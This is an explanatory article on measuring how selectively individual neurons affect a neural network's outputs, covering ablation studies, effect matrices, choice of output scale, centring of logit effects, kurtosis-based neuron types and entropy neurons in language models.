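# Measuring how selectively a neuron affects a model's outputs

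## Neurons, outputs and the table of effects

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into outputs by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers computed in between are the values of hidden units, which researchers usually call neurons. Later layers mix each neuron's value with many others, so changing one neuron can shift many outputs, one, or almost none. Researchers measure these shifts by changing a neuron's value directly and recording what happens to the outputs. They use the measurements to predict the side effects of editing or removing a neuron and to test claims that a neuron has a particular function.

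*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a neuron that receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer and multiplies them by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A fixed function then replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron's value, called its activation, is 0.666. A neuron "fires" on an input when its activation is high. In image networks that slide one small filter across the whole picture, most researchers count the filter as a single neuron, and many say "unit" instead of "neuron".

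In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify handwritten digits. It is small enough to serve as a running example. The input is the 784 pixels of an image, two hidden layers have 20 and 10 neurons, and the last layer has ten units, one per digit. The network classified 94.64% of 10,000 test images correctly. An "output" here is any quantity whose change we measure, such as the network's score for "4" on one image or the percentage of all fours that it classifies correctly. Meyes and colleagues measured this percentage for each digit.

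### What happens when a neuron goes missing

An intervention sets a neuron's value by hand and lets the rest of the network run as usual. An ablation is an intervention that removes the neuron's information, for example by fixing its value at zero. Meyes and colleagues ablated one neuron at a time by zeroing all the weights that lead into it, then tested the damaged network on the same 10,000 images.

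The effect of removing a neuron varied widely. Removing unit 12 in the first hidden layer lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by around 30 on 6 and 8, and by less than 10 on the other four. Removing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, with by far the largest drop on the digit 1. Removing unit 6 lowered it by only 1.4 points. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7.

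All of these numbers are effects in the following sense:

effect of neuron *i* on output *j* = average over inputs of (output *j* with neuron *i* intact − output *j* with neuron *i* ablated)

With the subtraction in this order, a positive effect means the neuron was supporting the output. Unit 3's effect on the digit 5 is therefore −5.7. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods that intervene on networks, gives a more general definition of the same difference. Its "indirect effect" is the output with the neuron at its natural value minus the output with the neuron at some other value. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses zero as the other value and calls the resulting change the neuron's causal effect.

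Looking at the weights that lead out of a neuron is no substitute for an experiment. Mozer and Smolensky explained in *Skeletonization*, in the late 1980s, that large outgoing weights can cancel each other, or feed units that are already near their maximum or have little influence of their own. They also trained a small network with four inputs, where the first input alone determined the right answer and the second merely correlated with it. The trained network's connection strength for the second input was more than a third of that for the first (1.23 against 3.15), yet removing the second input made a negligible difference.

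### The effect matrix

Repeating the measurement for every neuron and every output fills a table, the effect matrix, with one row per neuron and one column per output. The first hidden layer of the digit classifier would give 20 rows and 10 columns. Here is a smaller table with invented numbers, five neurons and four outputs, all on one common scale:

| Neuron | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
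|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A real layer can have thousands of rows, too many to read one by one, so it helps to summarize each row with two numbers. The impact score should measure how much the neuron affects the outputs overall. It should be the same for A, B, D and E, whose effects each add up to 8, and a hundred times smaller for C. The preference value should measure how concentrated the neuron's influence is on a few outputs, regardless of its size. B and C should tie for the highest value, because C's effect, though small, is entirely on output 1. A should have the lowest.

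D and E fall somewhere in between, and their order depends on the formula used for concentration. D has the larger single effect (5 against 4) but affects all four outputs, while E affects only two. The formula also doesn't record which output the neuron affects most, so a neuron with effects (0, 8, 0, 0) would get the same two numbers as B.

The drop in overall accuracy can hide a large effect on one output because it averages over many. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied an image network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they removed one unit that fires on beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23% and on "bedroom" by 15%. With equal numbers of test images per class, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or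 about 0.06 points. Mozer and Smolensky's one-number measure of a unit's relevance, the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, can hide effects in the same way. They trained a network on a rule that covered fifteen of sixteen cases, plus one exception. The unit for the rule scored 1.49 and the unit for the exception 0.17, so the exception unit was the natural one to trim, although the network would get the sixteenth case wrong without it.

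Averaging over inputs also hides information. A neuron that raises an output on half the inputs and lowers it equally on the other half has an average effect of zero. Shultz and Elman's *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* describes an earlier scheme by Sanger that kept the inputs separate, with an entry for each combination of output, hidden unit and input pattern. Sanger's entries were products of weights and activations rather than results of interventions, but a table of intervention effects could use the same layout.

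Language models fit the same format. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a set of 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They multiplied one neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of three answers: the capital (Austin), the state (Texas) and the city (Dallas). These measurements fill one row of the table, with a column for each answer. For most of the questions, rescaling this neuron alone could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, so those two columns moved in opposite directions.

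The result also bears on whether the rows should be neurons. Mueller and colleagues point out that a meaningful feature often corresponds to a weighted combination of many neurons rather than to a single one. Arora and colleagues found that neurons do better than this suggests. About 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's behaviour on a grammar test, which is about as few as when researchers use features learned specially for the purpose.

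### Firing, affecting and depending

People use "selective" for at least two properties of a neuron, and often confuse both with a property of an output.

*Response selectivity* concerns what makes the neuron fire. Zhou and colleagues give a standard formula for it: the neuron's mean activation on images of one class minus its mean activation on images of all other classes, divided by the sum of the two means. A neuron that averages 0.9 on bedrooms and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. The formula doesn't use the network's outputs. Neither does a more elaborate measure in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which takes the probabilities that a neuron fires on speech with different emotions and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Entropy can also be computed from a neuron's effects, as we do later,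 so readers have to check what a formula was applied to before they can tell which kind of selectivity was measured.

*Effect selectivity* concerns which outputs change when the neuron changes. It is a property of a row of the effect matrix, and it is high for B and C and low for A.

The two can differ because they depend on different parts of the network. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) distinguish two functions. The first maps the input to the neuron's activation. The second maps that activation, together with the values of all the other neurons in the layer, to the output. They argue that an ideal explanation of a neuron should describe both functions, perhaps in different words. For example, Feucht and Bau describe a unit in an image classifier that fires on snow. The classifier has no output for snow, but removing the unit lowers accuracy on the class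 "ski resort" by 9 to 10%.

Two papers give direct evidence that knowing what activates a feature or neuron does not tell you how it affects the output, or vice versa. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares written descriptions of language-model features, some based on the inputs that activate a feature and others on its effects on the output. Each type did better on the test that matched its source, often by up to 15 to 30%. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) took the single neurons that responded most selectively to a concept and forced them to a set value. This made the text worse but did not turn it towards the concept.

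*Localization* concerns how many neurons an output depends on, and it is a property of a column. A selective neuron does not imply a localized output. In the invented table, B affects only output 1, but output 1 depends on all five neurons. An output can also be localized even if the neuron that affects it most is unselective. Only A and D affect output 3, and A, the least selective neuron in the table, contributes two thirds of the total.

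By 2000, researchers had posed both the row question and the column question for artificial networks. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin built a matrix of neurons by tasks, estimating each entry from many combinations of removed neurons. They defined a neuron's "specialization" from its row and a task's "localization" from its column. Localization is the standard deviation of the column divided by the largest value that standard deviation could have, so it is 0 when all neurons contribute equally and 1 when a single neuron does everything. If we rescale each column of the invented table to add up to one, localization is 0.35 for output 1 and 0.67 for output 3. The researchers also designed a ten-neuron network, whose wiring they knew completely, in which the activity of neuron 9 closely tracked the network's performance but contributed nothing to it.

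### Side effects, and what a neuron is "for"

When someone wants to weaken one ability of a model and leave the rest alone, the rows of the effect matrix show what else the edit will break. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) gives a small-scale example using words with two meanings, such as "match" and "light". It removed groups of neurons from GPT-2, an early language model, and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Removing neurons that responded to one meaning raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and barely changed it on sentences with the other (−0.10). Neurons that did not distinguish the meanings were no use for such an edit; for "match", removing them hurt predictions equally for both meanings.

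Some side effects are far larger. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, zeroed three neurons in a 70-billion-parameter model and asked it for the capital of France. With one neuron zeroed, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74. The probability fell to 0.46 with two zeroed and to 0.000005 with all three. The first neuron's row in the table, taken alone, would have given little warning of this drop. Anyone who prunes a model to save memory would want to know where such neurons are.

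Claiming that a neuron or group of neurons is "for" a task also implies something about its row in the table, namely that removing it should hurt that task more than others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies this test to the sets of parts that researchers had identified as responsible for each of six language tasks. Sets of individual neurons mostly passed, though for one of the six tasks, removing its set left accuracy on that task unchanged. Sets of larger components failed, because removing them hurt other tasks about as much as their own, or more. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) have since filled in an effect matrix for 46 tasks, where each row is the set of neurons that matters most for one task and each column is a task.

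Passing the test is still weaker evidence than it sounds. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran it on the processor of an early video game console, which engineers understand completely. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time in simulation and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, but some transistors stopped exactly one. By the logic of the test, one that stopped only Donkey Kong might be a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that only one of the games happened to need. The measured effects and the pattern along each row were correct, but the columns covered only three games, which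 are a poor list of the things a transistor could be for. With a fourth game, the same row might have looked quite different.

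## Choosing the outputs and the scale on which they are compared

Jonas and Kording's "Donkey Kong transistor" depended on which games they tested. The measure recorded for each output matters as much as the choice of outputs, because a neuron can look selective by one measure and unselective by another. For a classifier, a researcher can record each class's raw score, its probability, the percentage of its test images that the network gets right, or the loss, a penalty that grows as the right answer becomes less probable. For a network that predicts a quantity, such as a temperature or a price, the output is the quantity itself.

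### The same neuron measured four ways

Suppose a classifier has four outputs, and one of its neurons adds 1 to the raw score, or logit, of output 1 and does nothing else. The network turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

probability of output *j* = exp(logit *j*) / (exp(logit 1) + … + exp(logit *n*))

Take two images whose right answer is output 1. With the neuron removed, an ambiguous image produces the logits (0, 0.5, 0, 0) and an easy image produces (9, 0, 0, 0). Putting the neuron back has these effects:

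| What we record | Ambiguous image | Easy image |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of output 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Probability of output 1 | +0.21 | +0.0002 |
| Loss | −0.69 | −0.0002 |
| Answer | wrong becomes right | no change |

The logit effect is the same on both images. The probability effect is about 900 times smaller on the easy image, because the network's prediction was almost certain even without the neuron. Accuracy is coarser still, because it changes only when the top answer changes, and then by one whole image.

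Probabilities also spread the effect over outputs that the neuron doesn't act on directly, because they must add up to one and whatever output 1 gains, the others lose. On the ambiguous image, the four probability effects are 0.21, −0.10, −0.06 and −0.06. So when a neuron acts on a single logit, only half of its total absolute effect on the probabilities is on that output.

Logits are therefore suited to measuring what a neuron contributes regardless of what the rest of the network is doing. Probabilities or accuracy are better for measuring how changing the neuron would affect the network's behaviour, although the result then depends on how hard the test inputs are.

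Loss picks up small changes that accuracy misses, but in language models its average over ordinary text can be too coarse to measure the effect of a single neuron. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that switching off one neuron in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, changed the loss by almost nothing, so noise could easily hide the effect. The researchers instead ranked the neurons in each layer by a quickly computed estimate of their impact and switched off groups with similar ranks. The top group, 0.8% of the neurons, changed the loss 159 times as much as a group from the middle of the ranking. Like overall accuracy, average loss can also hide a large effect on a few outputs, such as a few words that rarely appear in the test text.

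### Putting the outputs on one scale

Suppose a network forecasts two quantities, and removing a neuron shifts each of them by 3 units. The row (3, 3) is an even split, so the preference value, which compares the entropy of the effects with the highest entropy possible for that many outputs, is 0. But if the first quantity normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 30, a shift of 3 is large for the first and small for the second. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of its output gives (3, 0.1). The first output now has 97% of the total, and the preference value rises to about 0.79.

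When outputs have different units, a neuron's effects on them must be rescaled before they are compared. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies the effects on it by a thousand, which can make a neuron that affects all outputs evenly look selective without any change to the network.

The standard deviations should come from the intact network, over one fixed set of inputs, so that every neuron's row is divided by the same values. This method exaggerates small shifts in outputs that hardly vary. If an output has a standard deviation of 0.01, a shift of 0.05 counts as 5, more than the shift of 3 in the example, even though a change that small may not matter. Dropping such outputs or setting a minimum divisor is sensible.

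Even when both outputs are measured by accuracy, the losses can be compared in percentage points or as fractions of the original accuracy. If removing a neuron lowers accuracy on one task from 90% to 80% and on another from 20% to 10%, both losses are ten points and the preference value is 0. As fractions of the original accuracy, the losses are 11% and 50%, and the preference value is 0.32. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* uses fractions to combine two different measures. It divides a neuron's effect on accuracy by the model's total accuracy, divides its effect on loss by the total loss, and averages the two results.

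Standardising changes what is compared, so it isn't always an improvement. Raw effects are better when the unit matters, for example when each output is a cost in dollars.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

Neuron A in the invented table has effects (2, 2, 2, 2). Whether it matters at all depends on whether the columns are logits. Suppose a neuron adds the same number *c* to every logit *z*. Since exp(*z* + *c*) = exp(*c*) × exp(*z*), the factor exp(*c*) appears in every term of the softmax formula and cancels:

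exp(*z*ⱼ + *c*) / Σ exp(*z*ₖ + *c*) = exp(*c*) exp(*z*ⱼ) / (exp(*c*) Σ exp(*z*ₖ)) = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*z*ₖ)

If the columns are logits, removing A leaves the probabilities unchanged, so A has no influence on any prediction despite its impact score of 8. If they are accuracies, removing A lowers accuracy by two percentage points in every class.

The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting the row's mean from every effect in it. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, built this step into the weights of GPT-2 for the reason just given. Here is what it does to the invented table:

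| Neuron | Raw effects | Preference value | Centred effects | Preference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | undefined |
| B | (8, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | (6, −2, −2, −2) | 0.10 |
| C | (0.08, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.06, −0.02, −0.02, −0.02) | 0.10 |
| D | (5, 1, 1, 1) | 0.23 | (3, −1, −1, −1) | 0.10 |
| E | (4, 4, 0, 0) | 0.50 | (2, 2, −2, −2) | 0 |

Centring correctly removes A and makes B and D tie. D's effects are (4, 0, 0, 0) plus a constant 1, so D shifts the probabilities in the same direction as B, but only half as far in logits. After centring, both rows are proportional to (3, −1, −1, −1).

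The drawback is that the two neurons, which each act on one output, tie at 0.10, close to the bottom of the scale. Centred effects add up to zero, so the positive and negative effects have the same total size, and a single output can account for at most half of the absolute total. The most concentrated row possible is therefore an even split between one raised and one lowered output, which scores 0.5 among four outputs. With two outputs, the centred effects are always equal and opposite, so the preference value is always 0 and cannot distinguish between neurons in two-class tasks. The maximum score rises with the number of outputs, but even with 50,257 of them, the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, a neuron that acts on one logit alone scores only 0.44.

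Since adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, we could subtract a number other than the mean. Subtracting the median leaves B at (8, 0, 0, 0) and turns D into (4, 0, 0, 0), so both get a preference value of 1, and A still drops to zero. The median also gives the smallest sum of absolute effects of any constant we could subtract, so it doesn't inflate the impact score.

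E is harder because any number from 0 to 4 is a median of (4, 4, 0, 0). The preference value is 0.5 if we subtract 0 or 4, but 0 if we subtract 2. No formula can settle which number to subtract, because raising outputs 1 and 2 by four has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering outputs 3 and 4 by four. A researcher who has one comparison in mind can avoid this problem by recording the difference between two logits, such as "Austin" minus "Texas", because any constant added to both cancels.

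### How many outputs, and which ones to merge

A neuron that affects two outputs equally and no others has a preference value of 0 if the table has two columns, 0.5 if it has four and 0.75 if it has sixteen. With a column for every entry in GPT-2's vocabulary, the value is 0.94. The value rises because the entropy of an even split between two outputs is always 1 bit, while the maximum entropy for *n* outputs is log₂ *n* bits, which makes the preference value 1 − 1/log₂ *n*. Preference values from tables with different numbers of columns are therefore not comparable, and adding columns that a neuron doesn't affect makes it look more selective. The effective number of outputs doesn't have this problem, since it is 2 in all of these cases.

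Duplicate columns have the opposite effect. A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a common word often has four tokens: "on" and "On", each with and without a leading space. Suppose these four forms are among the sixteen columns of a table, and a neuron raises all four equally. Its preference value is 0.5, although it promotes only one word. If we merge the four columns into one, the value is 1.

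How to merge outputs depends on the measure. Probabilities add, so the probability of getting "on" in any form is the sum of the probabilities of its four forms. The logit of a merged group is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its members' logits, so a neuron that adds 2 to the logit of each form adds 2 to the group's logit, not 8. For accuracy, one can pool the test examples.

Merging tokens can also hide what a neuron does. One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues describe raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers tokens that don't. Much of this effect would cancel out in a table that merges the forms of each word. Whether to merge tokens therefore depends on whether the question is about the differences between them.

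Correlated outputs raise a milder form of the same issue. In the place classifier that Zhou and colleagues studied, the unit that fired on beds mattered for both "youth hostel" and "bedroom". A researcher studying kinds of room might merge these classes, but one who wants to know which labels will fail after an edit should keep them separate. Either choice is defensible if the researcher makes it before looking at the effects, because grouping outputs on the basis that one neuron affects them together guarantees that the neuron will look selective.

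### Fifty thousand outputs at once

For a neuron in a language model's last layers, researchers can estimate its effect on every token without running the model. The model carries a list of numbers, or vector, for each position in the text, and each layer adds something to it. When a neuron fires, it adds its own fixed vector, its output weights, multiplied by its activation. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one logit per token. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by this matrix therefore gives a whole row of estimated logit effects:

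effects on all tokens ≈ activation × (unembedding matrix × output weights)

The preference value works badly on a row this long because tiny effects add up. Suppose a neuron raises 100 tokens by 1 and moves the other 50,157 up or down by 0.01. The 100 tokens account for 17% of the total absolute change, and the preference value is 0.05. Gurnee and colleagues instead used three standard statistics of the row. The *variance* is the average squared difference from the mean. The *skew* is the average cubed difference, in units of standard deviations, and is positive if the extreme values lie mostly above the mean. The *kurtosis* is the average fourth power of the difference in the same units. Many researchers subtract 3 from it, as below, so that a bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. Fourth powers give most of the weight to outliers, so the neuron in this example has a kurtosis of about 450.

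Idealised neurons with 1,000 tokens show how to read the three numbers together:

| Type of neuron | Effects | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | 9.8 | 95 |
| Suppression | −1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 95 |
| Partition | +1 on half, −1 on half | 1 | 0 | −2 |

All three statistics start by subtracting the mean, so adding a constant to every logit doesn't change them. Skew and kurtosis also don't depend on the overall size of the effects. Variance therefore measures roughly what the impact score does, and kurtosis roughly what the preference value does. But kurtosis is only useful for rows with many outputs, because its maximum grows with the number of outputs. With four outputs, even neuron B has a kurtosis of −0.67, which is lower than that of a bell curve.

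Gurnee and colleagues found neurons of all three types in GPT-2 Medium. A prediction neuron raises the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket, and a partition neuron separates tokens with a leading space from those without one. Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the model, but suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them in the last layers. The pattern was nearly identical in five copies of the model trained from different random starting points, and largely the same in Pythia, another family of language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) used the same kurtosis measure to select clear examples in OLMo-7B, a later open model, and these were also in the last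 layers.

The suppression neurons show why the sign of an effect is worth keeping. Those that lower the logits of years fire far more often when the next token is a year, so someone who looked only at when they fire would probably conclude that they promote years. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many of them together produce a good estimate.

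These types came up in a search for "universal" neurons, meaning neurons that fire on the same inputs as some neuron in each of the other copies of the model. Only 1 to 5% of neurons were universal, but almost all the universal neurons in later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. The share of universal neurons grew from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at the next checkpoint.

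They also set all universal neurons to zero and measured the KL divergence, a single number for how far the model's probabilities move. It rose substantially, with by far the largest effect from the first layer. Zeroing all the other neurons changed little, which is surprising because they make up about 95% of the total. This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Because KL divergence adds up changes over the whole vocabulary, it can indicate how much a group of neurons matters but not whether the group favours particular words.

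### Neurons that act through normalisation

One neuron in GPT-2 Medium fitted none of the three types. It had the 15th largest weights in the model, but its logit effects had the lowest variance of any neuron. Training penalises large weights, so weights this large presumably do something useful. But a neuron in the final layer can affect only the logits, and according to the matrix calculation, this one barely affected them.

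The calculation leaves out the normalisation before the unembedding, in which the model subtracts the final vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Most of what the neuron adds lies in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits, but it still makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks everything else. If the logits go from (4, 2, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 0, 0), the top probability falls from 0.85 to 0.61 while the order stays the same, so the model becomes less confident in the same answer. When Gurnee and colleagues set the neuron's activation to higher and higher values, the divisor grew dramatically, the rank of the correct token hardly changed, and the entropy of the probabilities rose. They called this neuron an entropy neuron. A second neuron, with output weights pointing almost the opposite way, lowered the entropy. The explanation is incomplete, since raising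 the first neuron's activation also lowered the entropy in some cases.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the explanation directly. They picked six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small with large weights and low logit variance, and compared them with 100 random neurons from the same model. For each neuron they made two measurements on ordinary web text:

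total effect = average |loss with the neuron intact − loss with the neuron fixed at its mean|

direct effect = the same, but with the divisor in the final normalisation held at its original value

If a neuron works by changing the divisor, its direct effect should be much smaller than its total effect. The two did not differ significantly for the random neurons. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was substantially smaller, and for some it was only a small fraction of the total. The proportion of the total effect that runs through normalisation, 1 − direct/total, was about 80% for entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Most of the entropy neurons' effect in those two families must therefore have another explanation.

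Stolfo and colleagues also found that the six entropy neurons add this length almost entirely along about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional vector space. The unembedding maps vectors along those directions to nearly zero.

Entropy neurons seem to do almost nothing if we record how often the model's top token changes, but they have a large effect if we record the entropy of its output probabilities. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which lets the model predict the second half with high confidence. Stopping one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average cut the entropy in the second half by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

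The same researchers also found *token frequency neurons*, which affect the whole vocabulary. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. They would look unselective by a preference value, like A, but they do change the probabilities, because the amount they add differs from token to token. In Pythia 410M, when one of them fires more strongly, the model's predictions move closer to the tokens' overall frequencies. Oddly, this happens because the neuron lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, which suggests that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

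Later work has confirmed the role of normalisation in GPT-2 and narrowed what entropy neurons can explain. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the divisor throughout GPT-2 with fixed numbers while briefly retraining the model. Fixing any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its mean increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation. In a control copy that kept normalisation and received the same amount of extra training, the effect shrank but did not disappear, so retraining accounts for part of the change and removing normalisation for the rest.

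They also checked how accurate the matrix shortcut is. For attention heads, which move information between positions, its estimates of the direct effect were off by about half the effect's typical size. Without normalisation, the error was zero. The error for neurons may differ, but a row of effects computed from weights alone is an approximation, even in the last layer.

Another source of error in earlier layers is that later parts of the model can undo what a neuron adds. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined 45 components of the language model Chinchilla that had large direct effects on the logits. Across 1,024 prompts, some of these components had a median total effect of zero but still mattered on particular prompts. The researchers had planned to discard components with low total effects, but decided against it because the results varied so much between prompts.

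Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from the base models they are built on. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected ten entropy neurons in each model, by large weights and low logit variance, and found that the base and chat versions shared most of them, with very similar weight statistics.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, used a different set of outputs. They gave models a false statement followed by its own beginning, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is", and sorted the answers into three categories: copied from the prompt ("Japanese"), recalled from training ("English") or neither. Then they fixed the entropy neurons at their average and counted how many answers changed category. They defined entropy neurons as those with low logit variance and a large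 share of their output in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. They did not require large weights, because the neurons in Llama-3-8B that meet these two conditions have relatively small weights.

In Phi-1.5, a small model, holding twelve entropy neurons fixed changed more answers than doing the same to nearly any of 100 random sets of twelve neurons. Most of the changes were towards copying, so the entropy neurons normally suppress copying, but the effect is small. Of the answers that had been neither copied nor recalled, 2.5% became copies, compared with 0.3% for the random sets. Of the recalled answers, 0.4% became copies, compared with 0.2% for the random sets. The entropy neurons stood out less from the random sets in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

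It is also unclear how entropy neurons could cause these changes, because the models always gave their most probable answer, and shrinking all logits by the same factor can't alter which answer that is. The changes presumably come from the neurons' small direct effects on particular logits, not from this rescaling.

### One neuron, several groups of words

A low kurtosis or preference value can mean that a neuron affects all outputs a little, or that it affects several unrelated groups of words, each quite specifically. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to recover such groups from the weights alone.

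They first checked that kurtosis picks out neurons with a single clear theme. Earlier researchers had collected neurons that each promote one concept. The median neuron in this collection had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

The method then gradually rotates one neuron's weight vector towards the direction that gives the highest kurtosis across the vocabulary. A penalty for moving too far from the original keeps the vector related to the neuron. The result is a "vocabulary channel", a vector that strongly affects one small group of tokens. The method hides those tokens and starts again from the original weights, up to 50 times.

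Some tokens were so rare in training that their entries in the unembedding have extreme sizes, so a search for high kurtosis picks them out. Avrahamy and colleagues exclude these "glitch tokens" in advance. Gurnee and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing each token's effect by the length of its unembedding vector, a form of standardising.

Neuron activations in Gemma-2-2B can be positive or negative, and a negative activation reverses every effect. For example, when one neuron in layer 18 has a positive activation, it promotes words such as "negative" and "positive", dashes, and the symbols that close a block of code. When its activation is negative, it promotes "wasn't" and "didn't", words for "until" in several languages, and "wait" and "waiting". Averaging the effects over both cases could hide both functions.

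To test whether the channels are separate, Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel at a time from the output weights of 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two in Gemma and two in Llama-3.1-8B. They then fed the altered weights back into the model and had it describe their content. Removing a channel cut the frequency of its tokens by 87 to 90%. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised the frequency of those tokens by 14 to 24% on average, though the effect varied widely.

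This is good evidence that the weights contain distinct groups, but not that the neuron can affect one group at a time. Avrahamy and colleagues note that all of a neuron's output channels act together whenever it fires, so an intervention on its activation still affects every group at once. Channels therefore help to explain a row of the effect matrix, but they don't replace it. Changing only one group requires editing the neuron's weights.

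## Intervening on a neuron and averaging over inputs

To fill one cell of the effect matrix, a researcher runs the network on an input and records the output. They then run it again on the same input, but replace the neuron's value and compute all later layers from the changed value. The effect on that input is the first output minus the second, and the cell is the average of this difference over many inputs. Each run produces every output, so the same two runs supply the neuron's whole row for that input. The researcher should use the same inputs for every neuron, since otherwise two rows may differ only because their inputs did.

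In causal inference, do(neuron = *v*) means setting the neuron to *v*, rather than selecting inputs on which it happens to equal *v*. Inputs that make a neuron fire usually have other things in common. If a neuron fires on snow, the pictures that activate it often contain skis too, so comparing them with other pictures would attribute the skis' influence to the neuron. The difference on one input is called an individual causal effect, and the number in the cell is an average causal effect.

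Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to a network's inputs in *Neural Network Attributions*, but it works equally well for hidden neurons. Since a neuron can take many values and none of them obviously means "off", they set it to values across its whole range, calculate the average output at each one, and compare each result with the average over that range. A table with one number per cell needs a single value *v*, and the choice of *v* can determine whether a neuron looks important.

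### Zero, the mean, or a value from another input

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a neuron whose activation is always 1, whatever the input. It carries no information, but later layers still add its value into their sums, so setting it to zero changes the output. Compare it with a neuron that is 0 on one input and 2 on another. Suppose each neuron feeds an output with a weight of 8. These are the effects on the two inputs:

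| Replacement value | Neuron always at 1 | Neuron at 0, then 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8, 8 | 0, 16 |
| The neuron's mean (1 for both) | 0, 0 | −8, 8 |
| Its value on the other input | 0, 0 | −16, 16 |

Zeroing either neuron has an average effect of 8, so we can't tell from the averages which one carries information. With the other two replacements, the constant neuron has no effect, which is the right result if we want to measure information.

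*Zeroing* measures the effect of deleting the neuron and changing nothing else. That may be the right measure for pruning, where the constant neuron does matter because the output falls by 8 without it. An engineer could avoid the damage by adding 8 to the output as a fixed term. Hintze and Adami chose zero because it comes closest to removing the neuron, but they warned that it can have unwanted consequences.

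A simple check is to hold the neuron at each of two values. *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011), a study of simulated creatures with small evolved brains, did this with units that could only be 0 or 1. A unit was supplying a constant if only one setting did harm, and storing or processing information if both did.

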